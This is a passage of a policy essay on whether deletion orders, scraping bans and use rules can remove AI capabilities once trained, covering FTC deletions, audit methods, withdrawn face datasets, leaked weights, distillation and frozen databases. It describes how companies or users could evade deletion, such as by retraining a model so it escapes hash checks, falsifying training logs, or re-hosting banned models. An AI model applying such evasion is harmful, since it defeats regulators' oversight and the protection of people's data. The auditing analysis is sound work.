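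Suppose a company earns an extra $3 million by using unlawfully obtained photos to reach the market a year early. If the regulator cannot fine the company and catches only one such company in four, deletion would have to cost the company more than $12 million to make using the photos unprofitable. If by then the company can train a lawful replacement for $2 million, its expected loss from deletion is only $500,000.

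Deletion therefore deters most when a model is expensive, hard to replace and still valuable when the regulator acts. Those are also the cases in which Wilf-Townsend's worry about excessive punishment is most serious. A competent company can rebuild a face-matching model from other pictures, so deleting one is seldom excessive but also seldom a strong deterrent. Faster investigations would help more than harsher orders. The FTC opened its inquiry into OkCupid after a newspaper article in 2019, five years after the transfer, and took almost seven more years to settle.

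### Why a signature is not enough

The Cambridge Analytica case had already shown that a promise to delete data can be unreliable. After a newspaper revealed in 2015 that the firm held Facebook users' data, Facebook demanded that everyone involved delete the data and collected written certificates that they had, but it did not inspect any computers. In March 2018 The New York Times and The Observer reported that copies still existed. Britain's Information Commissioner then obtained a warrant and searched the firm's London offices.

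The FTC's certificates are backed by stronger penalties and oversight than Facebook's were. Everalbum's chief executive could have gone to prison for a false statement, whereas Facebook's counterparties had mainly risked a lawsuit from Facebook. The Everalbum order also lasts 20 years, during which the FTC can demand further sworn reports and records within ten days, interview employees, and pose as a customer. A disgruntled engineer who knows of a surviving copy could report it at any time. Lying is therefore risky, especially for a company with many staff, but the FTC still depends on someone noticing that a copy survives.

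For an investigator, checking whether the company still has the old model somewhere is a different task from checking whether the model it sells today comes from the forbidden data.

A search can find a copy of the model, but it can't prove that no copies remain. The larger network that Deng and colleagues published takes up 260 megabytes, so an employee could carry a model of that size on a phone. An auditor can search the company's servers, backups and software archives for files with the same hash as the model, a short number computed from a file's contents. This finds exact duplicates but misses a copy that has been trained for even one more step, because that changes the weights and therefore the hash.

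Before the deletion, the regulator could run a few thousand test photos through the old face-matching model and record the similarity score for each pair. Later it could buy the company's product under another name and run the same photos. Two separately trained models will score many close cases differently, so nearly identical scores would show that the company had renamed the old model. Heavy retraining would make the scores match less closely. The FTC's published terms for Everalbum don't provide for such a comparison, and once the company has destroyed the old model, it is too late to record its scores.

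### Checking how a company trained its model

For the second question, the best evidence is a complete record of the training. Auditors as well as developers could use Abdullah X's replay method, which repeats a logged training run and arrives at exactly the same weights. If the company claims it trained its new model without any forbidden photos, the auditor can rerun the training from the log and compare the resulting weights with the model's. If the company had replaced forbidden photos with permitted ones in the log, the weights would not match.

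Rerunning everything would cost as much as the original training, but an auditor can check a sample. Suppose that the company saved its weights at regular points, which divide the training into many segments, and falsified the log for a share q of them. If the auditor reruns k segments chosen at random, the chance of hitting at least one false segment is about

$$1-(1-q)^{k}$$

If the company falsified 5% of the segments, an auditor who reran 60 of them would catch it 95% of the time. With 1,000 segments, that would take 6% of the original computation. The auditor would also have to confirm that the product on sale uses the weights at the end of the log, and the company would need to have kept the log from the start. Everalbum had to keep "all records necessary to demonstrate full compliance" after its order, but that requirement doesn't help an auditor check models that a company trained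 earlier without records.

If there is no log, an auditor can run a membership test on the model, which estimates whether a given record was in the training set. These tests usually rely on the fact that models make smaller errors on examples they were trained on. A test can flag a record the developer never used, or miss one the developer did use.

The rates depend heavily on the model. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues developed one of the strongest tests in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022). On a small image classifier, it detected about 8% of the pictures used in training when the threshold was set to wrongly flag only 0.1% of unused ones. This is a poor test for someone who wants to know whether one photograph was used, because it misses more than nine out of ten training pictures.

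A regulator with a long list of forbidden records can reach a much firmer conclusion, because weak evidence about each record adds up to strong evidence about the collection. Suppose it tests 1,000 photos that the company says it never used. At the rates above, it should expect about one flag if the company is telling the truth and about 80 if it is lying. If the results for different photos are independent, an honest company would produce ten or more flags in only about one in nine million such tests.

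This calculation requires an accurate false-alarm rate, which is hard to establish for a real model. The regulator needs comparison photos that the company did not use but that match the forbidden ones in every other respect. If the forbidden photos are older or show more celebrities, the model may treat them differently for that reason alone. Carlini's test also requires the examiner to train many comparison models, which is practical for a small classifier.

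Most such tests work poorly on large language models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Michael Duan and colleagues tried several on models trained on a known collection of text and found that in most settings they barely did better than guessing. Most passages appear only once or a few times among billions in a model's training, so each has little effect on the model. No such test is needed when a model reproduces a long passage word for word, as ChatGPT did with GEMA's lyrics. But a model's failure to reproduce a passage is weak evidence that it wasn't trained on it, since the developer may only have blocked the output.

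A website owner can arrange better evidence in advance. Before publishing a page, the owner writes, say, 1,000 equally plausible versions of an invented sentence, publishes one chosen at random and keeps the rest secret. A model that was not trained on the published version has a 1 in 1,000 chance of assigning it a higher probability than all the others. This false-alarm rate is exact because the owner chose the version at random. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which a company may refuse to give without a court order, and a sentence that appears only once may leave no detectable trace. The method also cannot be used for pages that have already been scraped.

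A company that passed any of these tests could still give up the forbidden data and keep offering face recognition, as happened at Paravision.

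## What survives once datasets and weights have been copied?

A deletion order binds the company that receives it, but other people may already have copies of the data or the model. Researchers kept using two face datasets after the creators had withdrawn them, and a popular image generator returned within ten days to the website it had left. Small files that run on an ordinary computer are the hardest to get rid of. A model whose weights never left the developer's servers can be deleted completely, although other developers may already have copied some of its abilities through distillation.

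### Face datasets after their withdrawal

In April 2019 Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of celebrity photos from the web, and researchers at Duke University took down DukeMTMC, a collection of video of people on the university's campus. Critics had objected to how the creators collected the data and how others were using them. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) looked for what remained of both datasets. They also read 946 papers that cited either dataset, a third that had not been withdrawn, or material derived from any of the three.

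| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Still on two public archives | No copy found |
| Derived datasets with the original images | Five still available | Two still available |
| Models trained on it | In 20 repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing site | None found |
| Uses in papers from 2020, in a 20% sample | 54 | 73 |

If the sample is typical, papers from 2020 alone contained about 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives and 365 of DukeMTMC. Peng and colleagues treat their counts as lower bounds because they know of no systematic way to find every derivative. The same team reported in *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down* that many of the later papers using DukeMTMC appeared at the field's most prestigious conferences, so the reviewers evidently didn't object.

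DukeMTMC survived in a derivative after the original became unavailable. Other researchers had made a smaller dataset by cropping images of people from its video, to be used for recognising the same person on different cameras, and this version was more popular than the original. Software can probably do all of the cropping, so making a derivative takes far less work than filming a campus. Each derivative is also another copy that the original creators don't control.

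In 2019, a research group at Imperial College London offered a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, together with trained models, for a face-recognition competition. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) used that version to study what happens to people whose photos are in a realistic training set. Deng and colleagues also trained their face-matching network on a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M. Anyone who downloads their model today gets a network trained on a dataset that Microsoft withdrew years ago.

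Microsoft's licence allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited passing the dataset on. Even so, Peng and colleagues found models trained on the dataset in 18 GitHub repositories whose licences permitted commercial use. Microsoft removed the licence when it took down the dataset's website, so later users could no longer read the restrictions there.

Withdrawing a dataset can also persuade researchers to stop using it, if they understand that they should. Microsoft gave them little reason to think so when it told journalists that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". Some evidence suggests that use later declined. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects using the dataset in December 2022, compared with 21 in an earlier count. However, the two teams may have searched differently, and researchers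 may have moved on to newer datasets.

Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, whom Peng and colleagues quote, argue against letting withdrawn datasets disappear, because people need to be able to study the data behind systems that affect everyday life. Restricted access for auditors would meet that need better than a public download.

### Common Crawl and the publishers

Common Crawl, an American non-profit, copies billions of web pages a month into a free archive, which AI developers have used widely to train language models. Many publishers have asked it to stop copying their articles and to remove the ones it has. In November 2025 The Atlantic accused it of misleading publishers about the removals.

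Common Crawl's executive director denied this on the same day, but his explanation confirms that the old pages are still there. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025) writes that the archives' format prevents Common Crawl from editing them after publication without breaking the files' integrity. It responds to a removal request by leaving the pages out of later crawls and hiding the old ones from its public search tools. A publisher who searches for its own articles may therefore see "no captures" even though the archive still contains them.

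Common Crawl could delete disputed pages from its archive, so the obstacle is partly a choice. It could publish a new version of an old file without those pages, but everything after them would shift position, so it would also have to rebuild the index that records where each page begins. Researchers who had cited the old file could no longer check their results against the same data. These are real drawbacks for an archive of many petabytes (thousands of terabytes) with a steady flow of requests.

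In June 2026 Digital Content Next, a trade body for major American publishers, sent Common Crawl a legal letter. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, reports that the trade body demanded that Common Crawl stop scraping its members' protected content and remove what the datasets already hold. It also raised concerns about whether Common Crawl complies with such requests. Outsiders can check this for future crawls, since each new archive is public, and Skrenta has already answered the question for the older files.

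Even if the publishers won, Common Crawl could delete only its own copy. Developers who downloaded the archive in 2019 would still have the articles, and models trained on them would work as before. Deletion would mainly affect developers who had not yet downloaded the articles.

### LAION-5B and the models trained on it

LAION, a German non-profit, used Common Crawl to build LAION-5B, a dataset for training image generators. The dataset consists of more than 5.85 billion links to images on the web, according to LAION (2023). In December 2023, Stanford University researchers reported that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. LAION took the dataset offline and asked users to stop using it and delete their copies, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*.

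LAION released the cleaned version on 30 August 2024, after comparing the dataset with lists from child-protection organisations and removing 2,236 links, or about one in every 2.5 million (LAION, 2024). The Decoder explains that people who hold a dataset derived from the old version can use the new one to clean it. They don't have to, and LAION has no way to check whether they do.

An advantage of distributing a dataset as links rather than photographs is that when a website takes an image down, the link stops working for everyone who has the list. LAION thinks many of the 2,236 links were probably dead already. But anyone who downloaded the pictures before then still has them, and cleaning the list doesn't change a model that has finished training.

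The best-known such model is Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Runway created with funding from Stability AI. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, praised LAION's repairs but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. On 29 August 2024, the day before LAION's announcement, Runway removed the model from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of a model it no longer maintained.

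People had downloaded the model from that page more than six million times in the previous month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Civitai, another site for sharing models, still offered it along with hundreds of derivatives. By 7 September volunteers had put a copy back on Hugging Face. In November 2025 that copy's download counter, which normally covers the past 30 days, showed 2.36 million. If the two figures are comparable, monthly downloads had fallen by about three fifths in fifteen months, and competition from newer generators could explain much of that. Another copy, which Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes as a mirror of the withdrawn model, was still online in August 2026.

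It is uncertain how much of the model's ability to produce abuse images came from the illegal pictures. The IEEE Spectrum article attributes that ability to examples in the training data. But the known links to illegal pictures were a tiny share of the dataset, and a generator can combine things it learned from separate legal pictures. Offenders have also trained their own versions of such models on abuse images. Training a new model on the cleaned dataset is worth doing for the victims' sake, because the developer would stop using their pictures, but the new model would still need safeguards against misuse.

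### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

A model's weights are an ordinary file, and every copy works exactly as well as the original. A program loads the file into memory and runs the model on the local computer, without contacting the developer. The developer can shut down its own servers but cannot disable a copy on someone else's disk.

In February 2023, Meta released the weights of its language model LLaMA only to researchers it had approved. The next month, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and CyberScoop reported that the model was soon easy to find by torrent. In a torrent, everyone who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others, so there is no central server for a court or company to shut down.

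Meta (2023) sent GitHub a takedown notice on 20 March, and GitHub applied it to 403 linked repositories at once. The notice could remove pages from GitHub, but not the torrents or the copies people had already saved. Meta itself later released the weights of newer Llama models to the public.

Asking everyone to delete a file fails even if almost everyone agrees. Suppose that 1,000 people have a copy and each has a 99% chance of deleting it on request, independently of the others. The chance that no copy survives is

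$$0.99^{1000}\approx 0.00004$$

or about one in 23,000. One remaining copy is enough for its owner to share the file again. A request could still make the model much less convenient to obtain, which may matter when most misuse is casual.

#### Models of real people

Users saved a whole class of models from deletion in 2025. Civitai had hosted many small models that make an image generator reproduce a particular person's face and body, usually a woman's, and people used them to make sexual images without consent. In May of that year, under pressure from its payment processors, Civitai banned models of real people. It deleted at least 50,000 of them, according to research by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich.

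Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed the models. Its users were already organising an archive on the chat service Discord, and they wrote software to move models in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face under meaningless names, which a separate website matched to the models. That is up to a tenth of the number deleted, though users may have saved others elsewhere.

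Advance notice is fair to people with harmless models, but here it also gave the archivists time to make copies. Hugging Face could find many of the copies by comparing the hashes that Civitai lists for each model with those of files on its own servers, unless users had altered the files. 404 Media noted that Hugging Face's rules forbade sexual content made without consent but did not explicitly forbid models of real people. Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions.

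#### DeepSeek in Italy

In 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind a popular chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data. The order covered the service DeepSeek runs on its own servers. But the weights of several DeepSeek models are free to download, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, lists them as having no restrictions on use. Epoch also lists a DeepSeek model running at Fireworks, an American hosting company. An Italian who could no longer use the app could therefore use the same model through another firm, or run a smaller version at home.

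This is not necessarily a failure of the order. Someone in Bologna who runs the model on a home computer sends no conversations to China, so their privacy is better protected than it was in the app. The free weights are a problem only if the objection is to the model itself, for instance because DeepSeek trained it on personal data without a legal basis. A European company that offered the model to customers would have its own duties under the GDPR, but the authority would have to pursue each company separately.

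### Distillation

A capability can also spread without the data or the weights. In distillation, a developer uses one model, the teacher, to produce examples and trains another model, the student, on them. For language models this usually takes three steps:

1. The developer sends the teacher a large number of questions and saves the answers.
2. Software or people discard the bad answers.
3. The developer trains the student to make the remaining answers more probable.

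A developer can train a student model on a teacher model's answers without seeing the teacher's training data. If that data included banned material, the student can learn some of the resulting skill from answers that contain none of it. In a paper on its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek described using R1 as the teacher. It trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions, and they became much better at mathematics.

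In face matching, as with the small network of Boutros and colleagues, the student adjusts its weights to minimise

$$\lVert f_{\text{student}}(x)-f_{\text{teacher}}(x)\rVert^{2}$$

where x is a photo and f(x) is the embedding that each model computes for it. Any varied collection of faces will do for x, including licensed ones. Distillation passes on only the matching skill, so it cannot replace a reference database.

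The student mainly learns the skills that the questions bring out. If the teacher refuses to help with hacking, the student gets few good examples of it. This may be one reason why Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive hacking tasks in a joint evaluation by British and American government institutes. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. The result doesn't prove that Moonshot copied anyone, since a company could get the same result by training its model less on hacking.

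Once a developer withdraws a closed model, outsiders can no longer collect new answers from it for distillation, but they can still train other models on the answers they saved.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Withdrawing a closed model from the market is less useful if an equally capable open-weight model soon appears. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this delay by taking the best open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. The delay was only 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

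Other measurements give longer delays. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) use their own tests, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a separate measure for hacking.

| Measured by | Open-weight model | Ability | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo, the best American one | General | 6 months |
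| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | The best available at each time | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, for a model released in June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they use different models and dates. A developer may also tune a model for well-known public tests, which would make it look closer to the best closed models than it is in practice. These comparisons leave out models that companies use privately, so the delay behind the most capable model in existence is longer. For hacking, AISI found a shorter delay than the 6 to 10 months in its earlier evaluations.

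A model that is half a year behind can still do harm. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

On these figures, a rule that took a closed model off the market would usually deprive the public of the model's general abilities for two to eight months. Abilities that depend on scarce data would be unavailable for longer.

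### What limits the spread of copies

Most people download models from a few large websites rather than through torrents, so the rules of those sites determine how easy a model is to get. Civitai's ban shows that payment companies can change these rules faster than a legislature can, and Hugging Face shows how a second site with looser rules can undo the effect. A shared list of hashes would help the sites enforce a ban together. Some laws also make it an offence to possess certain models, which covers copies that never appear on a website.

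Size is a practical obstacle for the best language models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Even at half a byte per parameter, a common form of compression, the weights take up

2,800,000,000,000 × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

and a computer needs to hold nearly all of that in fast memory to run the model at a useful speed. That would take 18 specialised processors with 80 gigabytes each, far beyond a household budget. Users can rent access from a hosting company instead, but then a regulator has a company it can order to stop.

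Hardware becomes less of an obstacle over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Hardware is hardly an obstacle for older image generators and face-matching networks, because their files are so small.

Developers keep the most control over weights they never release. If OpenAI or Anthropic switches off a model, its customers lose access that day, and no volunteer can put it back online unless someone has stolen the weights. A regulator that wants the option to remove a capability later therefore has to act before the developer releases the weights.

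A copied model also stops receiving its developer's updates. Volunteers keep Stable Diffusion 1.5 online, but Runway no longer fixes its faults or trains it on new data.

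## Does a trained capability weaken when new data stops arriving?

The skill of matching faces or writing text hardly fades when new data stops arriving, and developers can keep improving it with other data. The best argument for a data-collection ban is that a system without fresh data gradually loses value, even if nobody deletes anything. This happens slowly for face search. If a reference database stopped growing today, searches in five years would probably still find about nine-tenths as many people from the same population as they do now. A language model has no information about events after its training data ends, but web search makes up for most of that.

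### How ageing affects face search

As people age, new photos of them become harder to match with old ones. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) measured this effect in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, a NIST report. They built a reference database from the earliest police mugshot of each of 3.1 million adults, then searched it with more than ten million mugshots taken up to 18 years later.

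The table gives the share of searches that missed the right person for two programs: Paravision's, which is one of the most accurate, and Anke's, which is near the middle of the field. Under "Top result", a search counts as a miss if the right person did not come first. Under "Strict threshold", the program returned only very similar faces, so that only one in 1,000 searches for somebody outside the database produced a false match.

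| Years between photos | Paravision, top result | Paravision, strict threshold | Anke, top result | Anke, strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.19% | 0.57% | 0.55% | 3.3% |
| 4–6 | 0.29% | 1.4% | 0.90% | 8.4% |
| 8–10 | 0.36% | 2.8% | 1.2% | 14.8% |
| 12–14 | 0.49% | 4.9% | 1.6% | 22.8% |
| 14–18 | 0.30% | 6.5% | 2.0% | 28.3% |

Paravision's top-result figure improves in the last row, probably because the people with the longest gaps between arrests differ from the rest. Ageing matters much more under a strict threshold, because an old photo can still be the best match without being a close one. Clearview's customers can work with or without a strict threshold. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) gives an example of a Clearview search in which the software at first returns nothing, and the investigator can then lower the threshold to get two leads.

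Mugshots are easier to match than most pictures on the web. Even the more accurate programs often missed over 20% of people in photos from airport-style kiosks, so error rates for a scraped database are probably higher than those in the table.

Children's faces change fastest. NIST tested Clearview's 2024 software on border photographs, with 1.6 million people in the database. When a photo from someone's early teens was ten years old, the software missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males, according to Grother. Those error rates are high for the field, but the software still found about four in five of these people as adults. A ban that froze the database would leave most of today's young teenagers findable in their twenties, if their photos were as good as those taken at a border.

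Grother and colleagues write that only taking new photos on a schedule, as passport offices do, can mitigate the effect of ageing on face recognition. Clearview's crawlers also add newer photos of people already in its database, though not on a schedule, and a scraping ban would stop these updates.

But better software can make up for some of the loss. Paravision's October 2018 version missed 29.2% of people under the strict threshold when the photos were 14 to 18 years apart. Its February 2021 version missed 6.5% in the same test. A company could therefore find more people in a frozen database after upgrading its software.

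### How quickly a frozen database loses coverage

The population also changes. Suppose that newcomers replace 1.2% of it each year, through births, deaths and migration, and that the database contains none of them. After *t* years, it keeps this share of its original coverage:

$$0.988^{\,t}$$

That is 94% after five years, and it would take 57 years to fall to half. To include ageing, let m(t) be the miss rate for photos *t* years apart and m(0) the rate for recent ones. The share of its original success rate that the system keeps is then

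$$0.988^{\,t}\times\frac{1-m(t)}{1-m(0)}$$

With the strict-threshold figures from NIST, this gives:

| Years after the last photo | Population change alone | With Paravision's software | With Anke's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 93% | 89% |
| 9 | 90% | 88% | 79% |
| 16 | 82% | 78% | 61% |

These figures depend most on how quickly people come and go. In a city where newcomers replace 5% of the population each year, coverage would fall to 77% in five years, even without counting the effect of ageing. But many newcomers are babies, whom police rarely need to identify, and many people who die are old and probably have few photos online, so the database loses less than the formula suggests.

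The second table also assumes that every photo was taken on the day collection stopped, but many would already be years old, so ageing would have begun earlier. Someone with several photos would be easier to find than someone with one, because a new picture has to resemble only one of them. Nobody has been able to check such an estimate on Clearview's database, because it has kept growing.

The information attached to the photos may go out of date sooner than the faces do. An officer who gets a match from Clearview still has to find the name on the linked page. The Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) found that 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. At a steady rate, that is a loss of 4.7% a year, about four times the rate at which the population changes in the example. Clearview reduces this loss by storing captions and profile names,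 but an old caption may give a former employer or a previous address.

### What language models miss after their cutoff

*TiEBe* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and other models on notable events from around the world. Accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 but dropped markedly for 2023 to 2025, the period that includes the models' knowledge cutoffs, the dates when their training text ends. Most models also refused far more often to answer questions about those last three years.

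Models are already less accurate about the period just before their training cutoff, because people keep writing about an event for years after it happens. *KoAGE* (2026) tested models on recently coined Korean words. Among words already in use before the cutoff, accuracy was 3.5 percentage points higher for each additional year of age, even after the researchers adjusted for how often each word appeared in a large collection of text. That collection only approximates the models' training data, so frequency may still explain part of the remaining effect.

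*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) examines models trained only on historical text, an extreme example of frozen models. It measures how well they predicted descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Their predictions began to worsen around each model's cutoff and were worse overall for the period after it. An ordinary modern model showed no such decline.

A developer's announced data cutoff is an unreliable record of when it stopped gathering data. Developers announce cutoffs to warn users about outdated answers, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that the real cutoff may be up to a few months later. A regulator would need better evidence to determine whether a company had stopped collecting data before a ban took effect.

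In measurements so far, skills hold up better than knowledge of events. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) gave nine models human-written puzzles posted online. All nine did worse on puzzles posted after the cutoff than on those from 2020 or earlier. The drop ranged from 6 percentage points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 24 for Grok 4.7. But only 56 puzzles were newer than the cutoff, and only the three largest drops were clearly distinguishable from chance.

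The researchers offer two possible explanations but cannot tell them apart. The weaker models may have seen some of the old puzzles in training, or the new puzzles may be harder in ways that affect weaker models more. Neither explanation would mean that a model's ability to reason had weakened. Opus 5.5 solved 60.7% of the puzzles that appeared after its cutoff, so most of its skill did not depend on having seen the answers.

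### How far live search fills the gap

A model can answer questions about events after its cutoff if a program finds relevant web pages and puts their text in the prompt. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots for 14 days, with 150 new questions a day about current news in six regions. On average, they answered 88.1% of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 95% correctly. No model could have been trained on that day's news, so the answers had to come mainly from search.

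The best systems of this kind scored roughly 60% on an older test in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024. Results still vary between products, with Gemini 3 Flash making a mistake about once in 22 questions and GPT-5 about once in seven. The researchers describe the conditions as favourable and warn that people may trust a system that is wrong 5% of the time more than one that is wrong 30%.

With a search tool, a company can keep an old model useful for years without training it on new data, and a ban that covered only the collection of training data would still allow this. But the model would then depend on fresh pages every time somebody asked about the news. If publishers or a regulator cut off the search tool, the model would lose access to current events the same day, whereas a ban on new training data takes effect only as the model's existing training data goes out of date.

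### Licensed, governmental and synthetic substitutes

A developer who loses access to scraped faces can still train a matching model on any other large and varied collection of pictures, but the reference database needs pictures of the people customers want to find.

#### Licensed photographs

Paravision offers some evidence that a company can do without its original training photos. It released its first model trained without the Ever app's photos several months before it submitted the version that did so well in NIST's ageing test. Developers do not disclose their training data to NIST, so the tested version may still have been trained on those photos. But Paravision's software has stayed competitive, and losing the photos evidently did not stop the company from improving it.

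Paravision also trains on public datasets, which may contain scraped faces, so its experience can't show how well licensed data works on its own. Licensed photos are also a poor replacement for Clearview's reference database, because most people have never sold a company the right to make their face searchable, and those who want to avoid identification have the least reason to do so.

#### Government photo files

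Governments already hold reference databases that do not depend on scraping. *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016), a Georgetown University report, estimated that police face-recognition networks covered more than 117 million people, about half of American adults. Many of the pictures came from driving licences. Licence photos show the face clearly and come with a verified name, and people have to renew them every few years, which limits the effect of ageing.

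The best programs do very well with files of this quality. In Grother's 2026 demonstration, ten programs searched for his 2004 portrait among photos of 12 million other people. A picture from 2021 was among those that returned the portrait as a strong first result. If the law lets police search the licence file, they may therefore lose little of their ability to identify local adults when they can no longer search the web.

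A government file is less useful for identifying foreigners who have never applied for a visa, and it doesn't show what someone was doing at a party or a protest. It is also less promising as training data than its size suggests. Grother and colleagues note that developers rarely train their software on customers' images, and NIST does not share its test photos with developers.

#### Synthetic faces

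Synthetic faces are computer-made pictures of people who do not exist. They are useless as a reference database because they identify nobody, but developers can train matching models on them.

In *Vec2Face* (2024), Haiyu Wu and colleagues generated up to 15 million images of 300,000 invented people. A model trained on all of them averaged 93.5% on five tests of whether two real photos show the same person. A model trained on about half a million real photos, about a thirtieth as many, averaged just under 95%. When the two training sets were the same size, the synthetic faces gave better results on a test that pairs photos of the same person at different ages.

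The generator was trained on real photographs collected from the web, so its synthetic data can pass on part of the benefit of scraping, much as distillation passes on a model's skill without its training data. A developer who kept such a generator could produce new faces for training after a ban, while one who started later would first need lawfully obtained photographs.

Gwangbin Bae and colleagues at Microsoft avoided this dependence in *DigiFace-1M* (2022) by drawing faces with computer graphics, using a model of facial shape built from scans of consenting people. Their matching model scored 96.17% on the same standard test where a small version of Deng and colleagues' network scored 99.53%, which means it made about eight times as many mistakes. These results are from 2022 and 2024, and newer synthetic sets may come closer, but the results already show that a ban on scraping faces would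 reduce a new developer's accuracy without preventing face matching.

### Who benefits when websites close

Websites can cut off the supply of new data without a law. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined the rules that 14,000 web domains set for crawlers to work out how much of C4, a large public training set, a developer could still collect with permission. Between 2023 and 2024, robots.txt restrictions came to cover about 5% of the text in C4 and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

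The C4 dataset comes from a Common Crawl archive of April 2019. If a newspaper blocks crawlers in 2024, its articles from 2019 remain in every copy of the dataset, and only developers who want newer articles lose access. About a fifth of websites use the services of the internet company Cloudflare, which began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025. Crawlers can ignore a robots.txt file, but Cloudflare's system tries to recognise them and block their requests.

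Firms that collected data before these changes have an advantage because they hold text that newcomers may no longer copy and have already earned money from models trained on it. Longpre and colleagues worry particularly about academic and non-commercial researchers, whom many of the restrictions also shut out. Large companies can buy some of the data they can no longer take for free. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts, far more than a university laboratory could afford.

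The advantage is smaller where the old data is public. A new company can still download C4 and much of Common Crawl's archive, so it mainly lacks recent text and whatever its rivals collected privately. If American publishers succeeded in having their articles removed from that archive, newcomers would lose access to those too. That may be fair to the publishers, but it would increase the advantage of companies that had already copied the articles.

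Early collectors have a much larger advantage in face search. No public archive offers a newcomer 60 billion searchable faces, and the EU now forbids anyone to build a new collection by scraping. Unless authorities can get an existing database deleted under data-protection law, the ban protects its owner from new competitors.

### Which capabilities need a steady supply

A capability needs new data when its answers concern particular people or events that keep changing. Clearview's alerts about newly posted pictures would stop when its crawlers stopped. A chatbot without search would fall behind the news within days and miss changes in laws or prices. But a face search would still find adults already in its database for many years.

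General skills don't need new data once training has finished. Grother and colleagues point out that face-recognition software normally stays fixed after installation until the customer upgrades it, so police forces already rely on frozen models. A language model likewise keeps its grammar and arithmetic. It can also still reason about code, but it may lack information about the latest version of a software library until somebody gives it the manual.

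A system that no longer receives new data can lose its customers long before it loses its abilities. Customers leave when a competitor offers something more accurate or up to date, and a ban may speed this up if competitors have lawful sources of data. But a model with no commercial value can still be harmful, because someone who wants to stalk a neighbour or make a fake nude doesn't need the best product on the market.

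## Which rules reach a capability that is already in use?

A use restriction limits who may run a system and for what purpose, regardless of how it was built. It can stop police from searching a database that no data-collection ban affected, and it usually applies to someone the regulator can reach. But it leaves the capability intact, and police in several American cities have avoided such rules by letting someone else run the search. Rules on supplying or possessing a system can go further, though the most relevant ones are too new to have a track record.

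| Rule | Who must obey | How a breach comes to light | Does the maker's location matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU limits on live face recognition | Police in the EU | Police reports to regulators, court cases | No |
| Swedish penalty for using Clearview | Swedish police | Press reports, then an investigation | Not for the fine, but erasure depends on Clearview |
| US city and state limits | Local police, sometimes other city staff | Public-records requests, reporters, trials | No |
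| Bill on US immigration agencies | Immigration officers | Lawsuits by individuals and states | No |
| EU ban on sexual deepfake systems | Providers and professional users | Test requests, complaints from victims | Not in law, but foreign providers are harder to punish |
| UK offence of possessing abuse-image generators | Anyone in the UK, and British people and companies abroad | Searches of devices, reports to hosting sites | Not for possession |

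### Live face recognition in the EU

The AI Act restricts live biometric identification in the same article as the scraping ban. Since February 2025, police have needed a special justification to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist as they walk past a camera. It must be strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

1. finding missing people or specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
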